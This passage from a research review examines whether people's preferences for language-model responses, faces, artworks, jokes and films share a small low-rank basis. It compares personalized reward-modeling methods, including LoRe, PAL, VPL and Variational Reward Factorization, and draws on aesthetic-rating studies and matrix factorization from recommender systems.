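| LoRe | 66.5 | 68.6 | 61.7 |
| PAL | 64.1 | 66.5 | 61.2 |
| VPL | 63.1 | 67.8 | 57.7 |
| The paper's new method | LoRe | 69.3 | 62.9 |
| **Basis rewards in the new method** | chosen from 2 to 50, not reported | 2 | 12 on PRISM, 8 on TL;DR |

LoRe beat the single reward on PRISM by 8.5 points in the original paper, but trailed it by 1.4 points in one rerun and 0.1 in the other. A shortage of answers cannot explain the second rerun's result, because the VRF paper's version of PRISM has about nine answers per training rater and ten per unseen rater. That is more than twice as many as Bose and colleagues used, which should have made personalization easier.

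The percentages are not directly comparable across columns, because the researchers prepared the data differently. Skywork-Reward without further training scored 56.8% on TL;DR in the original paper and 62.6% in *One Adapts to Any*, so the pairs, their formatting or the version of the reward model must have differed. The VRF paper replaces Skywork-Reward with Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and trains all of its parameters. It also builds each PRISM comparison from a rater's highest- and lowest-scored responses.

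The reruns are not clean evidence against low rank either. The VRF paper also includes a test of LoRe on PersonalLLM, the simulated population whose rewards have a rank of at most ten. In the most diverse version of that population, LoRe scored 89.0% and the single reward 90.4%, whereas Bose and colleagues had found 93.8% and 86.4%. LoRe can therefore lose to a single reward even when the low-rank assumption is true by construction, so its loss on PRISM is weak evidence that the assumption fails for people. LoRe may work less well with a fully trained language model than with frozen features.

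The TL;DR result is more consistent. LoRe beat the single reward in every version, by 0.5 points in *One Adapts to Any* and, in the VRF paper, by 1.8 points with 100 answers per training worker and 0.8 points with 150. These workers gave enough answers to show their individual tastes, so a small benefit from personalization is plausible. But all the papers rely on only about 40 workers doing one task, and repeating the random splits does not add new people.

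Methods without a small shared basis did about as well. In *One Adapts to Any*, GPO, a transformer that predicts a rater's next choice from the text features of earlier choices, matched LoRe's 68.6% on TL;DR. GPO doesn't assume that rewards are weighted sums of basis rewards, so LoRe's small lead on TL;DR is evidence that it helps to know who is judging, but it doesn't particularly support the low-rank form.

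### PAL and variational preference learning

Chen and colleagues report large gains for PAL on a version of TL;DR that uses preferences based on summary length instead of human choices. A majority of raters in this version prefer the longer summary, and a minority prefer the shorter one. With two prototypes and ten answers from each unseen rater, the larger PAL model was right 91.6% of the time, compared with 55.4% for a non-personalized model trained directly on the comparisons. Because the two groups have opposite preferences for length, one basis reward with signed weights can describe them both.

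Chen and colleagues tested PAL on people's choices between AI-generated images, using the Pick-a-Pic dataset. PAL was 2 to 2.5 points more accurate than PickScore, an existing reward model for images, on 7,804 comparisons that were not in PickScore's training data. PickScore is a larger, separately trained model, so the difference in accuracy does not isolate the effect of PAL's personal weights.

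PAL's results on human choices between texts vary from paper to paper. In Bose and colleagues' PRISM experiment, PAL scored 70.8% for training raters, nearly the same as LoRe, but only 59.0% for unseen raters. The corresponding scores were 61.7% and 61.4% in *One Adapts to Any*, and 60.8% for both groups in the VRF paper. The large gap in the first experiment therefore seems to come from that experiment rather than from PAL having a basis that works only for the raters who helped to create it.

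VPL assumes less about how people differ. In Bose and colleagues' experiments, it gives each rater a hidden vector with 512 dimensions, and a neural network computes the reward from that vector and the response. The network doesn't have to combine a few basis rewards linearly, so it can represent populations that LoRe can't. Yet VPL did worse than the single reward in all six comparisons in the table above. Its only clear advantage was in Bose and colleagues' TL;DR experiment with 100 answers per training worker, where it scored 62.9% against 60.0%.

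This isn't evidence for low rank over a more complex structure, because a flexible model with little data per rater may fail to learn raters' real tastes. The VRF paper attributes VPL's weakness to a known training failure in which the hidden vector stops carrying information about the rater when answers are scarce. VPL then behaves like a single reward with extra noise.

### Starting from the average rater

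*One Adapts to Any* offers a more specific explanation of why LoRe fails on PRISM. Its method, Meta Reward Modeling, also gives each rater a weighted sum of basis rewards, but every rater starts with the same learned weights, w₀. The method then adjusts these weights in one small step to better fit the rater's answers. Training adjusts both the basis rewards and w₀ so that the weights after this step also fit other answers from the same rater. When a rater has given few answers, their weights therefore stay close to w₀.

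With the same kind of features as the baselines, this method scored 64.9% on PRISM, half a point above the single reward. Fitting each rater's weights without the learned starting point reduced accuracy to 63.1%, close to LoRe's 63.0%. LoRe therefore probably did worse in this rerun because it overfit to three or four noisy answers. Keeping the weights near the average recovers that loss and adds a little more accuracy. The paper's highest score on PRISM, 65.3%, uses features from a newer version of Skywork-Reward, so part of the extra gain may come from better features.

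Meta Reward Modeling also gives extra weight to raters whose choices it predicts badly, on the view that they have unusual preferences. On PRISM, accuracy averaged 37.9% for the worst-predicted tenth of unseen raters, 43.9% for the worst fifth and 53.2% for the worst half. Scores below 50% may look like evidence that some raters' preferences conflict with the basis.

Chance alone can produce almost exactly these figures, even if all raters are equally predictable. Suppose a model has a 65% chance of being right on any pair, whoever the rater is, and each rater has nine test pairs, about the number in the VRF paper's version of PRISM. If raters are ranked by the model's accuracy on those pairs, the worst tenth would average 37%, the worst fifth 42%, and the worst half 53%. To find people whose tastes lie outside the basis, an analyst would have to identify the badly predicted raters on one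 set of answers and check whether they are still badly predicted on another.

### A gain that may come from topics or caution

In the reruns, Variational Reward Factorization has the largest lead over the single reward, at 1.7 points on PRISM and 2.0 on TL;DR. It uses an encoder to place an unseen rater in a 64-dimensional space, with a measure of uncertainty, instead of fitting the rater's weights directly. Each of the K basis rewards also has a position and uncertainty in this space. The closer a rater is to a basis reward, the more weight that reward gets.

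The method also changes how rewards become probabilities. For a pair of responses, let μ be the rater's weighted average of the K reward gaps and s² the weighted variance of those gaps. The predicted probability is

σ(μ / √(1 + πs²/8)).

If all the basis rewards that matter to a rater agree, s² is small and the formula is the usual Bradley–Terry one. When those rewards disagree, the prediction moves towards 50% and the pair has less influence on training. Predictions are therefore less confident for raters whose weights are spread over conflicting rewards.

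Without this adjustment, accuracy on PRISM fell from 61.8% to 58.2%, below the single reward's 60.1%. Removing the term that keeps the basis rewards apart had the same effect. The dozen basis rewards and personal weights therefore beat a single reward only with methods that also restrain the model, and a more carefully restrained single reward might have benefited too.

The single reward in the VRF paper was overconfident on TL;DR. With 150 answers per training worker, its log loss was 0.728, while predicting 50% every time gives 0.693. Assigning 61% confidence to every choice, to match its accuracy, would give 0.669. The personalized model was also overconfident, with a log loss of 0.720. On PRISM, the personalized model did much better than the single reward, at 0.635 against 0.686. But some of that improvement reflects better-judged confidence, so a fair comparison would give the single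 reward the same protection against overconfidence.

The results by number of answers also raise doubt that personal taste is the main source of the gain. On PRISM, the method's lead over PAL, its closest competitor, was largest, at 1.9 points, when the model had only one answer from each unseen rater. One answer contains at most one bit of information about which response the rater prefers. If personal taste were the main source, the lead should start small and grow with more answers from each rater, unless PAL uses additional answers better.

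However, one answer can reveal a lot about the topic, because the encoder receives the text features of both responses, and their average describes what the conversation was about. PRISM participants chose their own subjects, so someone whose first conversation was about religion may be more likely to have others on related subjects. The weights could then help to correct the reward for those topics even if all raters had the same taste. Giving the encoder the same texts but reversing the choices at random would test this directly, because any remaining advantage could not come from knowing which responses the rater preferred.

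The plausible names given to the learned basis rewards do not establish how many tastes people have. To illustrate eight basis rewards learned on PRISM, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 ten comparisons from the raters nearest to each one and asked what drove those raters' choices. The labels included "Conversational & Natural" and "Empathetic & Principled." Both training and unseen raters were spread over all eight. Training partly causes this spread, because it pushes the basis rewards apart and pulls raters towards the regions around them. A language model can also usually find a description for ten comparisons chosen at random.

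The researchers also tested whether better predictions lead to better responses. They generated eight candidates for each prompt and used each reward model to select one. They then gave GPT-5.1 the participant's profile and had it compare each personalized method's selection with the single reward model's. Variational Reward Factorization had the highest win rate against the single reward model, but GPT-5.1 did not compare it directly with the other personalized methods. The participants did not judge the new responses, so this result has the weaknesses of simulated raters.

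### How many basis rewards predict best

Bose and colleagues publish no singular values for their fitted rewards, and neither do the two rerun papers. The closest substitute is a comparison of accuracy at different values of K. Two of the papers include such a comparison with human labels, and the results lead to different conclusions.

In *One Adapts to Any*, increasing K from 1 to 2 brought a slight improvement, and larger values had no noticeable effect. With K = 1, raters can differ only in how sharp their preferences are or by having exactly opposite ones, while a second basis reward allows other rankings. The slight improvement therefore suggests that the model made little use of differences between raters, whether or not such differences exist.

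The stability above K = 2 does not show that two dimensions are enough to describe how raters differ. Meta Reward Modeling takes only one step away from the average weights and has few answers to learn from on PRISM. If raters differed in ten ways, the model might still be able to use only two of them. For the reasons given in the section on estimation, the best K should be read as a lower bound until adding more answers no longer raises it.

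The VRF paper compares K = 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. Accuracy peaked at 12 on PRISM and at 8 on TL;DR. A higher number for PRISM makes sense because its participants discuss far more varied subjects than the TL;DR workers, but accuracy fell only marginally above each peak. The comparison also starts at 4, so it doesn't test whether one or two basis rewards would do almost as well in this model.

The same comparison on PersonalLLM shows that the best K can differ from the rank. Accuracy there also peaked at K = 8, although the simulated raters combine ten reward models. Eight may have been enough for prediction because some of the ten are similar. The peak at K = 8 on TL;DR therefore can't establish that the workers' rewards have rank eight.

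The conflict between 2 and 12 on PRISM may arise because the extra basis rewards in Variational Reward Factorization can represent topics, add flexibility to the network or improve its uncertainty estimates, as well as represent tastes. Estimating the rank would require fitting the same model, with the same constraint on its weights, at every K from one upward, and repeating each fit with rater identities shuffled. It would also require many more answers per rater than PRISM provides.

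### Differences in strength of preference

Raters may agree about which response is better but differ in how strongly they prefer it. Imai and colleagues study this variation with MixDPO, which extends direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In DPO, the probability of choosing a response is σ(βΔr), where Δr is the reward gap and β is a fixed strength of preference. MixDPO instead treats β as a random variable and averages σ(βΔr) over a distribution learned during training.

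For example, suppose β is 0.5 or 3 with equal probability. The better response then has a 79% chance of being chosen when the reward gap is 1, and a 91% chance when the gap is 3. A fixed β of 1.31 also gives 79% at a gap of 1, but 98% at a gap of 3. The mixture therefore makes raters more likely to choose the worse response when the gap is large, and such a choice changes the language model less.

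Imai and colleagues trained two small language models on PRISM, Anthropic HH and the English part of Community Alignment. They report that aggregate performance improved by 11.2 points over DPO with Pythia-2.8B, the larger of the two. The gains were greatest on data where the learned distribution of β was wider. The model behaved much like ordinary DPO where preferences were homogeneous.

They also examined how well the trained models reflected the choices of different groups. They measured this by the preference margin, the difference between the log probabilities that the language model assigns to the chosen and rejected responses. With ordinary DPO, margins on PRISM and Community Alignment varied considerably by education, and groups with few comparisons tended to have lower margins. This doesn't show in an average over all comparisons, because large groups dominate it. On PRISM, MixDPO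 raised the average margin across groups while keeping the average across comparisons about the same.

The differences between groups should be read with some caution. Imai and colleagues tested each model on 425 randomly chosen comparisons per dataset, so a group that supplied 2% of them would have only eight or nine, and a few unusual ones could change its average a lot.

MixDPO draws a new β for every comparison and ignores raters' identities, so these results do not show that some raters have stronger preferences than others. The same distribution could arise from decisive and indecisive people, from easy and difficult prompts, or from occasional mistakes by everyone. To tell these apart, an analyst would fit a separate strength γ_i for each rater and check whether it predicts how consistently that person chooses on new pairs. Any improvement would appear in log loss but not in accuracy,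 because changing γ_i without changing its sign never changes which response the model ranks higher.

Even stable differences in how strongly raters hold the same preferences would not add a basis reward, because rewards that differ only in scale have rank one. The fit to Community Alignment therefore does not determine how many basis rewards its raters need. That dataset is better suited to the question than PRISM, because the median rater supplied 67 comparisons. An analyst could fit such a rater's weights on half of them and test the weights on the rest, which would number more than 30.

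## Dense ratings of faces, artworks, photographs and jokes

Unlike the language-model datasets, studies of faces and art often have many ratings from each person, of items that many other people also rated. In the London Set, for example, about 2,500 people each rated the attractiveness of the same 102 faces from 1 to 7. A table of this size could reveal a dimension of taste that shifts ratings by only 0.04 standard deviations of the noise, according to the formula in the section on estimation. The limit for the shared prompts in Community Alignment was 0.34.

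Higashi reanalyzed the London Set and nine other public datasets, with about 20,000 raters in total, to find out how people's ratings differ. The study can show whether small shared bases exist in human judgment, but not how many basis rewards RLHF needs, because tastes in faces or jokes may have more or fewer dimensions than tastes in chatbot responses.

### Four models of how raters differ

In the main analyses, each item i has eight numbers f_i that are the same for everyone. A neural network condenses a rater's known ratings into four numbers, z, and small networks then turn z into that rater's weights. The four models differ in what z can change.

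| Model | Predicted rating of item i | What differs between raters |
|---|---|---|
| D0 | w₀·f_i + b₀ | nothing |
| D1 | (w₀ ⊙ m(z))·f_i + b(z), with every m > 0 | emphasis on each dimension |
| D2 | (w₀ + W(z))·f_i + b(z) | emphasis and direction |
| D3 | the D2 rating plus u_i(z) | also reactions to single items |

The symbol ⊙ means that each population weight in w₀ has its own multiplier. Since b(z) is the same for every item, it cancels in comparisons, which makes D2 the low-rank assumption with signed weights and at most eight basis rewards. D1 also requires that nobody's weight on a dimension has the opposite sign to the population's.

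Higashi fits the models to nine-tenths of the raters. For each remaining rater, the encoder estimates z from, say, 20 ratings, and the model predicts the rest. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual ratings. Higashi gives every rater's scores the same mean and spread before fitting, so raters who differ only in strictness or sharpness count as identical. Any gain of D1 over D0 must therefore come from differences in how much weight raters give each dimension.

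The London Set also avoids two problems that complicate the PRISM results. Everyone rated the same faces, so personal weights can't improve predictions by reflecting which topics a rater favors. The baseline is each face's average rating among the training raters, and even a very flexible single reward could hardly improve on it.

The table gives the results for datasets in which people rated how much they liked something. The last two columns show how much the correlation rises from D0 to D1 and from D1 to D2.

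| Dataset | Raters | Own ratings used | Correlation with the average rating | Gain from reweighting | Further gain from free signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London Set faces | 2,501 | 20 | 0.590 | 0.033 | 0.001 |
| SCUT-FBP5500 faces | 60 | 500 | 0.777 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| LAPIS artworks | 551 | 100 | 0.436 | 0.123 | 0.021 |
| AADB photographs | 55 | 100 | 0.476 | 0.029 | 0.003 |
| EVA photographs (new to the model) | 175 | 100 | 0.425 (predicted average) | 0.017 | 0.020 |
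| Jester jokes | 5,517 | 50 | 0.341 | 0.056 | 0.004 |

### Faces

For faces, reweighting is enough. In the London Set, reweighting with 20 ratings from a new person raised the correlation from 0.590 to 0.622, and letting the weights change sign added almost nothing. Reweighting also raised the correlation from 0.416 to 0.441 for faces that neither the model nor the rater had seen.

Subtracting each rater's mean and each face's mean from the London ratings leaves 47% of the variance. Higashi split the raters into halves and compared the principal components of this residual between the halves. The first four agreed closely, with cosines of 0.99, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.92. The first component, a preference for male or female faces, accounts for 9.5% of the residual variance, while the largest component of pure noise in a table of this size would account for about 1.4%. The raters' deviations from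 the average therefore have at least four stable dimensions, although one of them might only reflect how widely people spread their scores.

These four components don't set an upper limit on the rank. Each later component is no larger than the first, so together they account for at most 38% of the residual. The rest is noise and any further tastes, and a single rating of each face isn't enough to separate them.

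In SCUT-FBP5500, 60 people each rated 5,500 faces, and personalizing predictions barely improved them, even with 500 ratings per person. Seven of the raters rated every face twice, and their deviations from the average rating on single faces correlated at only 0.12 between the two rounds. But when Higashi pooled thousands of faces, the pattern of similarity between raters was almost perfectly reproducible, with a split-half reliability of 0.975. So people can have stable differences in taste that are too small to help predict any one rating.

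The other face datasets measure how similar faces look, by asking people to arrange them on a screen or pick the odd one out of three. Reweighting sufficed in most of these too. The exception was an experiment in which 1,751 people arranged White faces, where D1 gained nothing and D2 outperformed D1 by 0.018. Higashi cannot yet interpret this result. Similarity judgments cannot reveal opposite preferences, however, because reversing an axis leaves all the distances along it unchanged. The evidence that people agree on which end of each axis is more attractive comes from the London Set and SCUT-FBP5500.

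D3 did not improve predictions for unseen faces in any dataset. In the London Set, its correlation on such faces was 0.203, compared with 0.441 for D1. This does not rule out item-specific taste, because the four numbers in z determine every offset in D3, so the model can capture a reaction to a face only if raters with similar z share it. Higashi fitted D3 only to face data, so there is no corresponding result for artworks or jokes.

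### Artworks

LAPIS contains 11,723 artworks, each rated by about 24 people on a scale from 0 to 100. The median person rated 479 artworks, and only about 4% of all possible person-artwork pairs have a rating. Still, each person gave far more ratings than the model has dimensions, and image features link artworks that different people rated.

Personalization helped much more with artworks than with faces. Reweighting raised the correlation by 0.123, to 0.554, and free signs raised it to 0.575. The average rating of an artwork is noisy with so few raters. But even a perfectly measured average would reach only about 0.47, by the formula for averages in the section on datasets, so a better single reward could not explain the gain.

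Higashi estimated each rater's eight weights directly from that person's ratings and found that a single direction accounted for 64% of the variance in weights between raters. This direction closely tracked the preference for abstract over figurative art. The participation ratio, the measure of effective dimensions used earlier for survey answers, must therefore lie between 1.9 and 2.3. This is good evidence of approximately low rank within the eight dimensions, but it doesn't cover tastes that those dimensions leave out.

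On the main axis, the population as a whole leans towards figurative art, but 28% of raters lean the other way. A smaller group, 9.6% of raters, has weights that point against the population's across all dimensions taken together. The rest of the 28% agree with other people on enough of the remaining dimensions to offset their difference on the main axis.

Self-reported traits did not identify these people. The z estimated from a rater's choices predicted their preference for abstract art well (R² = 0.82 for D1), but it did not predict their age and barely predicted their stated interest in art (R² = 0.02). Simulating raters from demographic profiles could easily miss such an axis.

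### What the sign check adds

Comparing D1 with D2 can understate how many people have reversed preferences, because D1 can learn both an axis and its opposite. In LAPIS, D1 fitted 16% of raters with a preference on abstractness opposite to the population's, nearly as many as D2 did (17%). The 0.021 gain from free signs is therefore a lower bound on what same-sign reweighting misses.

Higashi's sign check removes this flexibility by fixing the axes. For each rater, it compares a prediction that uses free weights with one that can strengthen, weaken or drop the population's weight on each dimension but not reverse its sign. The difference in correlation measures how much the sign constraint reduces accuracy for that rater.

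| Dataset | Average cost | Raters with a cost above 0.02 | Raters whose weights oppose the population's overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| London Set | −0.045 | 16% | 1.6% |
| SCUT-FBP5500 | 0.002 | 3% | 0% |
| EVA | −0.006 | 25% | 0% |
| LAPIS | 0.046 | 53% | 9.6% |

A negative value means the constraint improved prediction, because it kept noisy weights closer to the average. The exact values depend on the axes. Rotating the axes raised the average value for LAPIS to between 0.055 and 0.061, but the contrast between faces and artworks remained.

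For reward models with non-negative weights, the LAPIS result matters most when a developer chooses the basis in advance. If a model of artistic taste had "figurative" as a basis reward but not "abstract," its best weight on the axis that divides people most would be zero for more than a quarter of LAPIS raters. LoRe learns its basis, so it could avoid this in the same way as D1.

### A continuous spread

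Raters' scores on the main axis form a single hump whose tail extends past zero, and the raters who prefer abstract art are in that tail rather than a separate type. The bimodality coefficient, which is calculated from skewness and kurtosis, is 0.49, below the 0.555 that Higashi uses as the threshold for two humps. The scores are centered 0.62 standard deviations from zero, and a normal curve with that center would put 27% of raters on the other side of zero, almost exactly the observed share.

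Measurement error is unlikely to have merged two distinct types of people. The estimated weights have a reliability of 0.875, so if everyone belonged to one of two equally common types, the types would be more than five standard deviations of measurement error apart, with an obvious gap between them.

Simulations support the same conclusion. When Higashi reversed the preferences of 10% of simulated raters, free signs gained only 0.005. When simulated weights spread continuously, the gain was 0.032, and it grew with the amount of reversal in a rater's weights, as it did in LAPIS. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* reports a similar pattern in beauty ratings of photographs, where correlations between raters averaged 0.40 and formed one continuous distribution with a thin tail below zero.

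This continuous distribution counts against dividing people into a few types, each with its own reward function. Many LAPIS raters are near zero on the main axis and care little whether a work is abstract, so a model for lovers of abstract art would fit them poorly, as would one for lovers of figurative art. Many overlapping types could also produce a continuous distribution, but a few continuous weights would describe it more simply.

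### The same artworks with different raters

In *XPASS-Vis* (Hayashi, Takahara and colleagues, 2026), 129 people each rated about 230 artworks from a set of 2,345 taken from LAPIS. Most of these raters were Japanese or Chinese, and the researchers recruited them mainly through their own institution's mailing list. The original LAPIS raters were mostly European members of the public.

Higashi found much smaller differences among the new raters. Reweighting gained 0.028, compared with 0.123 in LAPIS, and free signs gained 0.007, compared with 0.021. The smaller number of people and ratings does not explain this, because reweighting still gained 0.093 when Higashi cut LAPIS down to the same size. Noise explains little of it. Repeated ratings correlated at 0.59 in the new sample and 0.71 in LAPIS, which should reduce the gain by only about a tenth. The two samples also differed in culture, age,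 recruitment and rating scale, so the cause remains unknown. The 28% therefore describes the LAPIS raters and should not be generalized to art ratings as a whole.

The axes transferred between groups of raters better than the spread of tastes did. Higashi applied the model fitted to the 129 XPASS-Vis raters to about 500 LAPIS raters, using 50 ratings from each to estimate z. Reweighting gained 0.085, close to the 0.092 the LAPIS model gained with 20 ratings. A basis learned from people with fairly similar tastes therefore also described people whose tastes varied widely. This is some of the best evidence that different populations can share a basis, though both models used the same image features, which may have made it easy to find the same axes.

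Hayashi and colleagues also had the same people rate fashion photographs and landscape videos, which allows a test of whether rater weights carry over between domains. Pairs of raters with similar tastes in one domain tended to have similar tastes in another, with correlations of 0.31 to 0.46. But reversing the population's preferences in art did not predict reversing them in fashion or landscapes. Since weights in one domain only partly predict those in another, a basis for all three probably needs more dimensions than a basis for one. However, the image features predicted fashion and landscape ratings poorly, so the comparison may understate the connection between domains.

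### Photographs and jokes

Results differed between the two photograph datasets. Free signs gained slightly more than reweighting did in EVA, but almost nothing in AADB. EVA's raters also differed along more axes than the LAPIS raters, with a participation ratio of 3.9. On the largest axis, 29% of them preferred still lifes and close-ups to landscapes and buildings, the opposite of the population's preference. Higashi found that the number of raters does not explain the difference between the datasets, but could not identify the cause.

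Jester is the only dataset of text. Its raters scored jokes from −10 to +10, and Higashi used ratings from the 11,067 people who had rated at least 50 of the 150 jokes. These people agreed with each other less than the raters in any other dataset, and differences between the jokes' average ratings accounted for only 8% of the variance. Yet allowing free signs helped little, so weak agreement does not by itself mean that people disagree about which end of an axis is better.

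For jokes, Higashi also varied the number of dimensions. With 50 ratings per person, reweighting gained 0.056 with 8 dimensions, 0.070 with 16 and 0.073 with 32. These gains don't establish the rank of joke preferences, because a simple collaborative filter did better on the same data. The filter predicts a person's missing ratings directly from patterns in other people's ratings, without first condensing the person into a few numbers. It gained about 0.10 with 50 ratings per person and 0.13 with 100.

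Higashi concludes that models with 8 to 32 dimensions miss some of the differences in people's taste for jokes. The plateau at 16 may therefore come from the model, so 16 is not an upper limit on the rank. The encoder may lose information when it condenses 50 ratings into z, or people's tastes may include many weak dimensions that the model cannot learn.

### How much the study can establish

Personalization helps only a little for everything except artworks. In the London Set, it raises the share of variance explained from about 35% to 39%. The measure closest to RLHF is accuracy at predicting which of two items a person will rate higher when the population likes both about equally. D1 was right for 57% of such pairs in the London Set, 62% in LAPIS and 54% in Jester. Guessing would be right for 50% in each dataset.

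The study is a preprint, and Higashi did not preregister the hypotheses or the analysis. Higashi formulated the four models after analyzing the first dataset, and came up with the explanation of the artwork results after seeing them. The second sample of raters is a useful check on that explanation, but it is only one sample. Higashi also set the number of dimensions to eight for the artworks, so those results show how tastes vary within those dimensions but do not establish the total number.

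### Why a large private share does not settle the rank

An older line of research measures how much of taste is private. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, had 95 women rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 male faces twice, a week apart. Among the women told to follow their own taste, agreement about the artworks explained 15.9% of the variance in their ratings, stable personal reactions 46.5% and error 22.6%. The private share of taste was therefore 46.5 / (46.5 + 15.9), or about 74%, for artworks, and 36% for faces. Counting a rater's general leniency as private taste raises these figures to 79% and 44%.

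The researchers needed the second session to separate personal reactions from error, which together made up 69% of the variance for artworks. The residuals that Higashi reports for the London Set (47%) and LAPIS (62%) also combine the two. Such a residual can overstate personal taste, as it did for the odor ratings that Higashi analyzed separately. There the residual was 68% of the variance, but it correlated at only 0.31 when people smelled the same substance again, and personalization brought no improvement.

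In *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, Bignardi, Smit and colleagues (2024) found a similar contrast between domains in ratings by more than a thousand Australian twins. Differences between individuals accounted for 69% of the variance for abstract images, 44% for faces and 35% for scenes. They excluded people whose repeated ratings correlated below 0.5, so these percentages apply to fairly consistent raters.

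Two principal components explained between 41% and 45% of the variance in each domain, but neither is clear evidence of a basis reward. The first was almost identical to a person's average rating, which cancels when the same person compares two items. The second correlated at about 0.7 with how closely a person agreed with everyone else, so it may partly reflect sharpness or carelessness.

The private share measures how far people deviate from the average, while the rank depends on how their deviations relate to one another. In this invented example, two populations of six raters judge the same four paintings, and each entry is a rater's stable deviation from the average reward.

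| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Rater 2 | −1, −1, +1, +1 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |
| Rater 3 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +1, −1, +1, −1 |
| Rater 4 | −1, −1, +1, +1 | −1, +1, −1, +1 |
| Rater 5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| Rater 6 | −1, −1, +1, +1 | −1, +1, +1, −1 |

Every deviation has the same size, and every row and column sums to zero, so both populations have the same private share. In population 1 the deviations have rank one, so one signed weight describes each rater. In population 2 they have rank three, the highest rank possible with four paintings when the deviations sum to zero.

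## What recommender systems show and where the analogy breaks

Recommender systems used low-rank models of taste long before personalized RLHF did, and with far more data. They show that people's tastes in films and songs share a basis that is useful for prediction but large. The most accurate models have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, whereas 2 and 12 basis rewards predicted best in the two PRISM reruns.

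### The Netflix Prize

In 2006, the DVD rental company Netflix released more than 100 million ratings, from 1 to 5 stars, that about 500,000 customers had given to more than 17,000 films. It offered $1 million to the first team to predict held-out ratings with 10% less error than Netflix's own system. The average customer had rated about 200 films, so the data contained about 1% of the possible ratings.

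Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, describe the kind of model that their leading team and most of its rivals used. It predicts customer u's rating of film i as

μ + b_u + b_i + p_u·q_i.

Here μ is the average of all ratings, b_u is the customer's leniency and b_i is the film's general appeal. Suppose the average is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 stars above the average film, and a critical customer gives 0.3 stars less than the average customer. The first three terms then predict 3.9 stars. The product p_u·q_i adds personal taste, where q_i is the film's positions on K factors and p_u is the customer's weights on those factors, which can be negative. The fit minimizes squared error on the known ratings, plus a penalty on large parameters. When a customer compares two films, μ and b_u cancel, leaving general appeal and the K factors.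 The reward matrix therefore has rank at most K + 1, with general appeal as the extra basis reward.

Adding factors reduced the error in every version of the model that Koren and colleagues tried, from 40 factors in the simplest version to 1,500 in the largest. All the errors they plotted lie between 0.875 and 0.91 stars. Netflix's own system had an error of 0.951, and winning the prize required 0.856. Each extra factor helped very little, and the curves have no clear elbow.

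The strongest factors in Koren and colleagues' plots are easy to interpret. One separates lowbrow comedies and horror from serious films with strong female leads, and another separates quirky independent films from mainstream ones. *Annie Hall* and *Citizen Kane* have similar positions on both, so telling them apart takes a third factor. The plots are not evidence that the hundredth or thousandth factor would be as easy to interpret.

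Some of the later factors may not represent tastes. If a customer liked comedies in 2003 and thrillers in 2005, their row combines old opinions of some films with new opinions of others, and one fixed set of weights on the same factors may not fit them all. An account shared by a household causes the same problem. Extra factors can help a model with fixed weights fit such rows. Koren and colleagues found it particularly important to let leniency, appeal and personal weights change over time. But adding factors also reduced the error in these time-dependent models, so changing tastes do not fully explain why so many factors helped.

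### More dimensions than answers

In *Revisiting the Performance of iALS on Item Recommendation Benchmarks*, Rendle, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that a matrix factorization method from 2008 could compete with much newer methods when carefully tuned. On MovieLens 20M, a set of film ratings, its recall (the share of items withheld from a person's history that appear in the model's top 20 recommendations) rose from about 0.36 in earlier papers to 0.395. The best neural network scored 0.414, and recommending the most popular films to everyone scored 0.162. On the Million Song Dataset, the old method's recall rose from 0.211 to 0.309, and only one method did better. Across four benchmarks, it matched or beat each newer method in at least half of the comparisons.

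*Reenvisioning Collaborative Filtering vs Matrix Factorization* (2021) replicated an earlier comparison by Rendle's group and also found that factorization performed well against a neural alternative. These results are a reason for caution about the PRISM experiments, where LoRe beat the single reward in one paper but not in two others. Tuning alone improved the Million Song score by almost half, so a difference of a few points between methods may have little to do with their assumptions about taste.

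The tuned models were large:

| Dataset | People | Items | Entries per person | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix Prize | about 500,000 | over 17,000 | about 200 | still improving at up to 1,500 |
| MovieLens 20M | 136,677 | 20,108 | 73 | 2,048 |
| Million Song | 571,355 | 41,140 | 59 | 8,192 |
| MovieLens 1M | 6,040 | 3,706 | about 166 | 192 (the maximum allowed) |
| Pinterest | 55,187 | 9,916 | about 25 | 192 (the maximum allowed) |

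Rendle and colleagues capped their models at 192 dimensions on MovieLens 1M and Pinterest to match earlier work. Smaller models often did nearly as well. With 64 dimensions instead of 192, one accuracy score fell only from 0.730 to 0.722 on MovieLens 1M and did not change on Pinterest. On MovieLens 20M, the gains from adding dimensions leveled off at around 1,024, while on the Million Song data they continued to about 8,192. Rendle and colleagues suggest that the song data might have a very high rank.

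The method fits a table of ones and zeros, where a one means that a person played a song or rated a film highly, and a zero usually means that there is no record. It therefore has to model which items people come across as well as which they like, so its dimensions can't be counted as tastes in the way that basis rewards can. A film's release date or a song's place on an album could help predict what people come across, even if nobody's preferences depend on them.

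The tests on MovieLens 20M and the Million Song data used people whose histories were not used in training. Rendle and colleagues kept the item vectors fixed and fitted each person's weights to 80% of their history. For the average person in MovieLens, that meant fitting 2,048 weights to about 58 films. The penalty makes this possible. The fitted weights are a combination of the 58 films' vectors, so they can vary in at most 58 directions.

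The same algebra applies to an unseen rater of language-model responses. If a penalty pulls the rater's weights towards the average, ten comparisons can move those weights in at most ten directions, whether the basis has 10 rewards or 2,000. A model with a large basis can still fit well, but its predictions in all other directions are the same as for the average rater.

### A good fit without a few tastes

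Even a successful fit with a few hundred dimensions does not imply that people have only a few hundred tastes. Udell and Townsend object to the common explanation that film ratings are low-rank because a few genres describe films well. Their theorem covers tables in which every entry is a function f of the person's hidden traits and the item's hidden traits. It assumes that the traits are bounded and that f is very smooth, meaning that its derivatives of order k grow no faster than a constant times M^k for some number M. For a table with m rows and n columns, there is then a matrix of rank at most

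8 log(m + n + 1) × (1 + 2(C_u + C_v + 1)/ε)²

that matches every entry to within ε times the largest value of f. The constants C_u and C_v depend on f and the traits, but not on the size of the table. As the table grows, the bound on the rank therefore grows only with the logarithm of its size.

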